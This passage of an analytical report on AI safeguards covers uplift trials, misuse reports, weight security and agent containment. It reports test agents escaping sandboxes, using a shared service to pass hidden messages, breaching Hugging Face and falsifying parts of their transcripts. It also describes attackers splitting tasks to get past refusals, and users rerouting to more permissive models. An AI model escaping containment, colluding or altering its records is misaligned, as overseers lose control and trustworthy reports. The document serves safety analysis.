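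Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through almost every procedure. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

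The invented example assumed that an unguarded model made success ten times as likely and so added 46.8 deaths a year. With the trial's estimate of 1.4 times, the model would add about two deaths a year, and at the top of the trial's range about eight. However, the trial's tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared a model plus the internet with the internet alone, but was too small to give a statistically significant result.

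The effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of those two percentages. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

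The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices could therefore understate how much models help a more dangerous group.

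Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion goes too far. The figure comes mainly from what participants chose to write, and someone who doesn't mention a safeguard may never have encountered one. The questions came from biology benchmarks, and a well-designed filter should let many of them through. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with its ASL-3 protections. The finding is better evidence that safeguards seldom interrupted this kind of work in 2025 than that they would fail to stop someone making a weapon.

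The largest study of attack planning comes mostly from researchers at Amazon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study counted an improvement as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who started a plan with the model and for people who used it to revise one.

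Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The test is strict, so the model may still have helped in fields that fell short, and people did use it to improve the practical side of their chemical plans. Amazon then trained the model further, strengthened its filters and repeated the test, and the guarded model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that Bowen and colleagues recommend, and it measures people's performance instead of refusals. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how much uplift remained, and nobody could carry out the plans to check the experts' grades.

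A refusal rate can't fill that gap because, as *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) points out, it doesn't measure what information remains in the answers that users do receive. Mahato tested six arrangements of safeguards for biology assistants. Two passed a test of selectively blocking risky requests, but both passed because of the underlying Claude model, not the safeguards added around it. Mahato doesn't claim that the results show any reduction in biological risk.

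None of these studies compared guarded and unguarded models in a laboratory. A three-group trial like Anthropic's, but with people doing physical work on a harmless substitute, would measure much more directly how much of the models' help the safeguards remove. It would need to be large, because Hong and colleagues had about 75 people in each group and still couldn't determine whether the models helped at all.

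### When blocked users go elsewhere

The calculations so far assume that a blocked user has only ordinary tools to fall back on. In practice, the user may turn to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run and which is usually easier to jailbreak.

To continue the invented example, suppose an open model gives each attacker a 1 in 25,000 chance of success each day, four times the chance with ordinary tools. Everyone could use it, so the expected toll would be 20.8 deaths a year even if the closed model didn't exist. Under the strongest safeguards in the table, attackers who kept trying to break the closed model would cause an expected 13 deaths a year. They would have a better chance of success with the open model, so the expected toll would still be 20.8.

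The safeguards still prevent 31.2 of the 52 deaths that an unguarded closed model would lead to. Those 31.2 deaths are 67% of the added risk (down from 83%) if the baseline is a world with no AI models, and all of it if the baseline is a world that already has the open model.

Once an open model becomes as helpful as the unguarded closed one, the toll returns to 52 whatever the closed model's developer does. Safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public from a given capability only until open models catch up in it. The gap on general benchmarks may not show how long that will take, because an open model could catch up at different times in chemistry and in writing software. A developer that relies on this delay should estimate it for the particular threat and update the estimate whenever someone releases a strong open model.

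### Should risk be relative?

Some developers judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond existing models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with Beam, the company's first open-weight model, rates the model's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cyberattack and loss of control. The company defines "Limited" to mean that the model doesn't materially expand the threats people face "relative to comparable open-weight models".

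There is a good case for the comparison, because if an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, withholding another one prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. Reflection AI also argues that open weights let researchers inspect models, find their weaknesses and make them safer. OpenAI applies similar reasoning in allowing itself to lower its safeguards after a competitor's release, as does Meta in setting its threshold at models that "uniquely enable" a threat.

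The main objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each make success 10% more likely than the best earlier model did, every developer can describe its own contribution as small, but together they make success 2.6 times as likely. The comparison also takes the earlier models' risk as given, even if nobody showed that it was acceptable. Mistakes are also harder to correct with open weights, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies.

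Relative risk is a reasonable way to estimate how much one more release changes the risk, if the release is compared with models that attackers can get and use. It can't show that the total risk is tolerable. To judge that, a regulator also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, which Anthropic used for ASL-3, and someone has to add up the risk across developers.

Some protections work no matter which AI model an attacker uses, even if the attacker switches models after being blocked. AISI gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, such measures reduce either an attempt's chance of success or the damage it does.

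## What misuse of deployed models shows

Records of real misuse might help measure what red teaming can't, such as how many people try to cause harm and how far they get. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published *threat-intelligence reports* describing people it caught misusing its models and what they did. Anthropic now does the same. Google also publishes threat reports, including a 2026 tracker of attempts to copy AI models by training on their answers.

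### What the companies count

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable ones and warns that they aren't typical, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how much misuse there was.

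The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of harm. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic found no evidence that the material reached a wide audience. A single subscriber in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service.

The next table shows how Anthropic found five operations and how far each had got.

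| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Its monitoring picked up the sustained activity | The attackers had broken into a handful of about 30 targets |
| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | The station was broadcasting the material daily |
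| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | The posts had reached no real audience |
| Guided-rocket program in Yemen | An internal investigation into suspected weapons work | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible | Its biology classifier blocked a request | A covert platform was already serving dozens of life scientists |

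Companies seldom give both the date when misuse began and the date of the ban, so outsiders can't calculate a typical delay, but some delays were clearly long. One hacktivist ran a campaign against European political groups for a month using stolen access keys. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to help place nearly 100 articles in real news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, when OpenAI announced the bans.

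Estimates of the damage are also often weak. OpenAI judges in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that a romance scam run from Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify. People who run such operations have reasons to exaggerate. CNA reports, for example, that the operators of a Russian influence campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

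Evidence from outside OpenAI supports other cases. The FBI publicly warned about a scam that OpenAI disrupted, in which criminals posed as lawyers and claimed they could recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes phishing accounts whose activity overlapped with that of groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

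Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

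People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result.

Claude's trained refusals failed first. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defenses, and they gave Claude tasks that looked legitimate individually. Monitoring did better, eventually detecting the group from its sustained activity, but only after the group had stolen data. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so its account doesn't show how long the group went unnoticed. Banning the accounts couldn't undo the intrusions, and Anthropic saw evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams.

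Outsiders could confirm very little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Security researchers criticized the omission, and some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's own findings partly support this doubt. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it told them.

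Even if the 80–90% estimate is right, it doesn't measure uplift. A well-funded state group could have paid people to do much of the same work, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organizations it would have attacked without Claude. The campaign is good evidence that Anthropic's cyber safeguards at the time could miss a serious attack until after it had succeeded. It didn't test Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment measures, which don't cover cyberattacks.

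### A better-documented campaign in 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gives more checkable detail about GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that ties the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The operators targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

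The group used Claude at every stage. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and kept revising the software until the products no longer detected it. This could weaken defenses that don't depend on any AI company's safeguards, because a new detection method may now delay a capable attacker only briefly. Anthropic says this is true "at least in theory" and doesn't measure how much time the group saved.

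Anthropic published technical indicators for this campaign. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's work is independent evidence for the method of attack, but the account of what Claude contributed comes from Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the group or how long the group had been using Claude.

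### Where blocked users go

A ban reduces harm only if the person gives up or has to make do with worse help. After the chikungunya case in May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location. The operator returned within days and then changed its platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. It had presented this change as a way to reduce excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code.

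In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting avian influenza to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have. If that judgment is right, the classifiers reduced uplift without stopping the research. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it couldn't see any help the researcher might have got from other companies' models.

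Users also move between companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Anthropic's Fable model to train its own model. It gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

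The safeguards in these cases may have succeeded by the relative standard discussed earlier, which Stein-Perlman also applies to misuse. But no single company's records can show how much worse the alternatives were.

### Caught misuse has no known denominator

The number of operations a company bans doesn't show what share of all operations it caught. Suppose it bans 20 in one year, out of 40, and 60 in the next. If there were 80 operations in the second year, the share it caught rose from half to three-quarters, and it missed 20 in each year. If there were 600, the share fell to a tenth, and it missed 540.

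The number of detected misuse cases is also uncertain, because investigators have to decide what counts as misuse. Anthropic described five biology cases, including the two above, but did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

Anthropic came closer to a usable rate when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. The search covered a defined group and period, so Anthropic could repeat it and compare the results. To give a rate, it would also need to publish how many accounts it searched and how much of their activity it could read. The chikungunya platform, for example, hid its users' requests by going through a service that kept no records.

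### Two quiet years

Nobody has publicly linked a mass-casualty attack to help from an AI model. This is very weak evidence that safeguards work, because such attacks would probably be rare even without them.

Suppose that without safeguards, people would use AI models to carry out one such attack every 50 years on average, and that effective safeguards would reduce this to one every 500 years. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in *t* years, when one is expected every *T* years, is:

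P(no attack) = e^(−t/T)

This gives a 96.1% chance of no attack in two years without safeguards, and 99.6% with them. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the safeguards were this effective, and otherwise thought them useless, should be about 50.9% confident after two years without an attack. Without safeguards, it would take about 150 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

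A single attack would be much more informative. The chance of at least one attack in two years is 3.9% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, so the same person's confidence in the safeguards should fall from 50% to about 9%. A society that waits for clear evidence from outcomes would therefore probably not get it until a catastrophe happened.

Developers can learn more from outcomes when harms are common, as with fraud and ordinary cyberattacks. If a scam defrauds hundreds of people a month and a new safeguard halves that number, the change should be visible within months, provided someone is counting the victims. Those results don't transfer directly to biological weapons, because the attackers, the help they need and often the safeguards are different.

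### Field studies that would tell us more

One useful study design compares misuse across levels of access. Companies already release models in stages. OpenAI, for example, planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders. Anthropic says that, apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging because those models have its strongest cyber safeguards. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so it was available for at most three of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic doesn't give misuse per thousand users for any model.

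Such a rate still wouldn't settle the matter, because vetted users differ from the public. A company could instead admit qualified applicants to a trusted-access program in random order and compare misuse among those admitted early with misuse among those still waiting. The two groups should be similar. The company would have to monitor both equally closely, because closer monitoring of one group would find more misuse there.

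Seeded test accounts would help estimate the total number of misuse operations, including those that go undetected. Authorized testers would open ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team and imitate known patterns of misuse, using harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The company would record how many of these accounts its monitoring caught and how quickly. If it caught 40 out of 50, its catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If it also banned 80 real operations over the same period, the likely total would be about 100, assuming that real operations were as easy to catch as the seeded ones.

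Seeded accounts could also show whether some companies' safeguards are always on, which Stein-Perlman doubts. Regular tests from every type of account, including contractors' accounts, might have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month classifier failure much sooner. Anthropic's September report gives no catch rate from tests like these. But attackers already run similar experiments. One developer that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most of the techniques failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

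Companies could also compare misuse before and after they change a safeguard. Anthropic could have published such a comparison when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, but it did not. Zhipu's retreat from Fable shows an attacker responding to a safeguard, but it is a single case with no comparison group.

Comparing the number of bans before and after a safeguard changes can mislead, because a better classifier may both stop more misuse and reveal more of it. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after GTG-1002, then described several further cyber operations in its September 2026 report. Attacks may have increased, or Anthropic may have got better at finding them. To separate these explanations, a company could run one unchanged detector over stored conversations from both periods. It could also roll out a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of accounts over several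 weeks and compare them with the groups still waiting.

Shared incident reporting would let companies track people who move between models. Companies already share some information informally, and this has worked in individual cases, including OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operation. A common database could also help estimate how many operations go unreported, through capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

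Suppose a company's monitoring finds 60 operations, outside investigators separately find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The company caught 12 of the investigators' 20, or 60%, which suggests a total of 100:

Total = (found by company × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both = (60 × 20) ÷ 12 = 100

The estimate assumes that an operation on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Careless operators are probably easier for everyone to find, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. The two lists also have to be compiled separately, so investigators would need to register their findings before sharing them with the company.

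## Containment of model weights and running agents

Filters, monitoring and bans work only while attackers use a company's own service. Someone who steals the model weights can run the model on other computers, where the company cannot filter requests, ban accounts or search records. The stolen copy also never receives the company's fixes. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a thief can undo it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. In the earlier invented example, the strongest safeguards removed 83% of the risk the model added, but they would remove none of the risk from someone with a stolen copy.

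A company can't get back a stolen copy of its model weights, and how far the harm spreads depends on the thief. A state might keep the copy for its own use, while a criminal might sell or publish it.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, provides the usual yardstick. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

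| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states |

Level 5 is far harder than the others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an early attempt to turn it into requirements for data centers, describes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". Defenders can't test against techniques they don't know exist. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack, ranging from those open to ordinary criminals to those only a state could manage.

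The most distinctive control is a limit on outgoing data, which works because model weights are far larger than the text a model sends to customers. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take nearly 12 days, yet the connection could still send customers about 250,000 tokens of text a second. The limit only delays a theft, so it needs an alarm that someone will act on. A thief with access to several data centers could also shorten the delay by copying a part from each.

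Other controls reduce the number of people and machines that can reach the weights. If two people must approve any access, one dishonest employee can't act alone, although two could collude and a hacker could take over both accounts. Isolation keeps the weights on a few machines that do little else. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, mentions that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Insider-threat programs add background checks, narrow permissions and staff monitoring. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data.

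Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 have similar names but are different standards. RAND's covers threats from insiders, many of whom Anthropic's excludes. In 2025, Anthropic and xAI claimed protection only against attackers who don't work for states, and OpenAI named no attacker. A company can therefore meet its own standard even if a foreign intelligence service could steal its strongest model. Excluding state attackers may be reasonable for a model that adds little to what a state can already do, but the company should say that it has excluded them.

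### Audits, break-in tests and proofs

An audit can establish that the controls a company lists exist and that its staff followed them during the period examined, but it can't show that they were the right controls. Before July 2026, an auditor could have confirmed that some of OpenAI's test agents had no direct connection to the internet, but those agents got onto the internet anyway.

In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break in. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers didn't find one with the skill and time they had, as with the red-team results discussed earlier. Testers also usually have to obey rules. They don't bribe employees, threaten their families or spend two years getting a colleague hired, all of which a state might do.

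Formal methods can give stronger assurance than testing, but for a narrower part of a system. Engineers write a mathematical description of one component, such as the rules that decide who may open a file, and prove that no sequence of requests lets an outsider in, including requests no tester would think of. But the proof holds only if the description matches the real system, and it doesn't cover anything outside the description, such as a careless administrator. As noted earlier, Amazon uses these methods for some of its security measures.

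### What is known about thefts

The public record of breaches at AI companies is thin. *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (Woollacott) describes an intrusion that became public only in 2024. The hacker took details from staff discussions but reportedly never reached the systems where OpenAI built its models. Companies may fail to notice thefts or keep quiet about them, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that security works.

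In a serious case of unauthorized access in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control over part of its research computing and obtained credentials for the service that stores its secrets. An intruder with that much control may also be able to reach model weights, depending on where the company keeps them, so containing weights and containing agents aren't as separate as their definitions suggest.

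Attackers can also get some of a model's value without taking the weights. They can train another model on its answers, as Zhipu tried to do, or steal the knowledge of how to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to that knowledge and identifies 44 ways to attack it. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect this knowledge, since an employee can convey some of it in a brief conversation.

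### Weights released on purpose

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. AISI found these models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, but that comparison understates the difference, because a user who can retrain a model doesn't need a jailbreak. Only the safeguards built into the model remain after its weights are published, and users can remove refusal training.

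A more durable approach is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

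The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after the weights are released, but 300 million tokens is small next to the hundreds of billions used to train even a model of this size. An attacker with more of the right text might restore more of the knowledge.

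O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use information missing from their weights when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool would do. This matters more for agents, which can search for themselves, than for a chatbot answering from memory.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later removed individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest models lost as much medical ability as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. This is encouraging, because larger models might instead have pieced together what the filter had removed. But these models were still far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

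Neither study measured whether a person with a filtered model would do worse in a laboratory. Filtering probably works less well for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it. For biology, filtering seems worth doing even in closed models, because someone who stole the weights would gain less. It would reduce the total danger less if an attacker could download an equally capable unfiltered model.

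### What OpenAI assumed in July 2026

Unlike weight security, which is meant to keep intruders out, confinement is meant to keep a running model in. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test of confinement. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, so confinement had to work by itself.

Under the plan described in OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own isolated computing space and was supposed to have no direct internet access. Agents that needed extra software got it from a shared internal service. The plan rested on two assumptions that proved wrong: that a limited connection to this service was safe, and that agents given separate tasks would stay separate. The agents used the service to leave messages for one another. They also found previously unknown flaws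 in it and used them to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they then got into Hugging Face's production systems, using credentials that other people had exposed online and flaws in those systems.

The tasks were part of the cause. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to search for a way out, so a test that uses only solvable tasks could make containment look much stronger than it is.

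### The warnings

This was not the agents' first escape, as OpenAI's own timeline shows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed |
| By May 26 | Other agents succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cyber test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
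| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resumed after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an unknown attacker |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents |

The alert on June 27 is the most troubling entry. The monitoring worked, and people looked at the result and identified the right test, but they let it continue. Better detection alone would not have helped because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages, even after the repairs in early July.

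Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. The July 19 alert was not about Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, twelve days after the agents reached the internet on July 8. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files that day and contacted Hugging Face.

### What outside investigators found

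*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so an instruction to stay within the task would not necessarily have stopped them.

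OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

The difference over whether agents altered records matters more for safety. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which an agent had disguised a command it ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the agents altered. Anyone relying on those monitors has reason to want an outsider to check whether they do.

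Wijk and colleagues report several limits on their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Because the records were so long, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions about what the agents they studied did, but they did not examine OpenAI's planned repairs or confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

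### Other escapes

Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three models, dating back to April. The company blamed misconfigured evaluations. In one case, a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Kovacs, in SecurityWeek, notes that Meta reported similar incidents and that the cases at both companies were tied to tests run by Irregular, which also helped write RAND's security levels for protecting weights.

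Some escapes became public only because outsiders noticed them. In May, OpenAI agents turned a German-language site for programmers into a message board, and researchers later traced more than 15,000 edits to them. According to The Next Web, which cites Reuters, no automated monitoring caught this, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks without making it public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, a number no court has yet tested.

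The best-documented later case is from September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an OpenAI research model that had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool gave no useful results, the model found a fault in the network's configuration and used it to question a public chatbot. The task was harmless and the connection was limited, but this happened two months after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI had good reason to be looking for such faults.

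### The rebuilt containment

OpenAI paused training its most advanced models for 11 days after the September escape and resumed on October 1. It now trains them and runs most of its evaluations without access to the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents practice browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages. The separation isn't complete, because staff still need some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments.

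OpenAI also placed several barriers around each agent, including network controls at two layers, so that an agent that breaks through one barrier still can't get out. The barriers may share weaknesses, as the layers of deployment safeguards do, so OpenAI had agents built on its strongest models attack isolated copies of the system. The agents escaped from their virtual machines and found a hidden way to communicate between tasks. OpenAI then fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for attempts to collaborate. Finding these weaknesses in a test is much better than finding them in an incident, but the test also showed that the first version of the rebuilt system had serious flaws.

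OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. It acknowledged in August that earlier controls had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes a new system in which probes like those in Anthropic's classifiers scan a model's internal activity for signs of deception or unauthorized action. A second model reviews what the probes flag, and investigating agents then examine the most serious cases before a person gets an alert. The system covers every reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

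The second model also checks a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because OpenAI isn't yet sure the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the probes miss one kind completely and the system samples each piece of an agent's activity independently, the second model has about an even chance of checking at least one of 14 pieces, and a 95% chance of checking at least one of 59. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a long campaign than a single quick act, though the second model still has to identify the misconduct in the pieces it checks.

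These controls are strictest during training. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once OpenAI's staff start using a new model internally, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's code and internal messages. At that stage OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behavior.

### What the replay and the September alert are worth

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in "well before" the models could access external services.

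The result is plausible, and some of the improvement should come simply from turning monitors on, since OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behavior during the July tests. But OpenAI built the new system after studying this incident, so the system should detect it. The agents in a recording also can't react to the detector. Agents that knew about it might have tried to avoid it, since some of the July agents were already trying to alter their own records.

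The timing is also unclear. OpenAI reported in August that the agents' first internet access in July was on July 8 and that the breach happened on July 11 at the earliest, a gap of at least two days. The 30-hour figure may count from July 9, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and reached the internet. If so, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier access. OpenAI also says agents were using another company's service by July 9, which is hard to reconcile with a warning "well before" they reached any external service.

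The September incident is better evidence because the model was live and OpenAI didn't know in advance what it would do. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that this let the team investigate while the run was still underway. The run had continued because the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

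A delay like that might have been good enough against the July agents, because an alert after 30 minutes and a stop two and a half hours later would still have come more than a day before the breach. The same delay would be far too slow for an agent that could do serious damage within an hour. OpenAI has since built a control that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. That should shorten the delay once someone gives the command, but in June the people who could have ordered a stop decided not to.

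One caught escape is also too little evidence to establish a catch rate. Monitors that caught only 5% of escapes would still have a 5% chance of catching the first one. Seeded tests like those described earlier, using harmless staged escapes, would give a better estimate.

Both the replay result and the September timings come from OpenAI. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses. This is more reassuring than finding none would have been, because it suggests the test was serious. Outside evaluators have warned that they haven't verified all the fixes. Under an agreement announced in November, METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to internal systems.

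OpenAI also claims that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its public coding product made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This reduces the number of attempts but does not contain those that still occur. A hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would leave seven, and one agent's discovery could be enough, since the July agents shared what they found.

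### Retesting against stronger models

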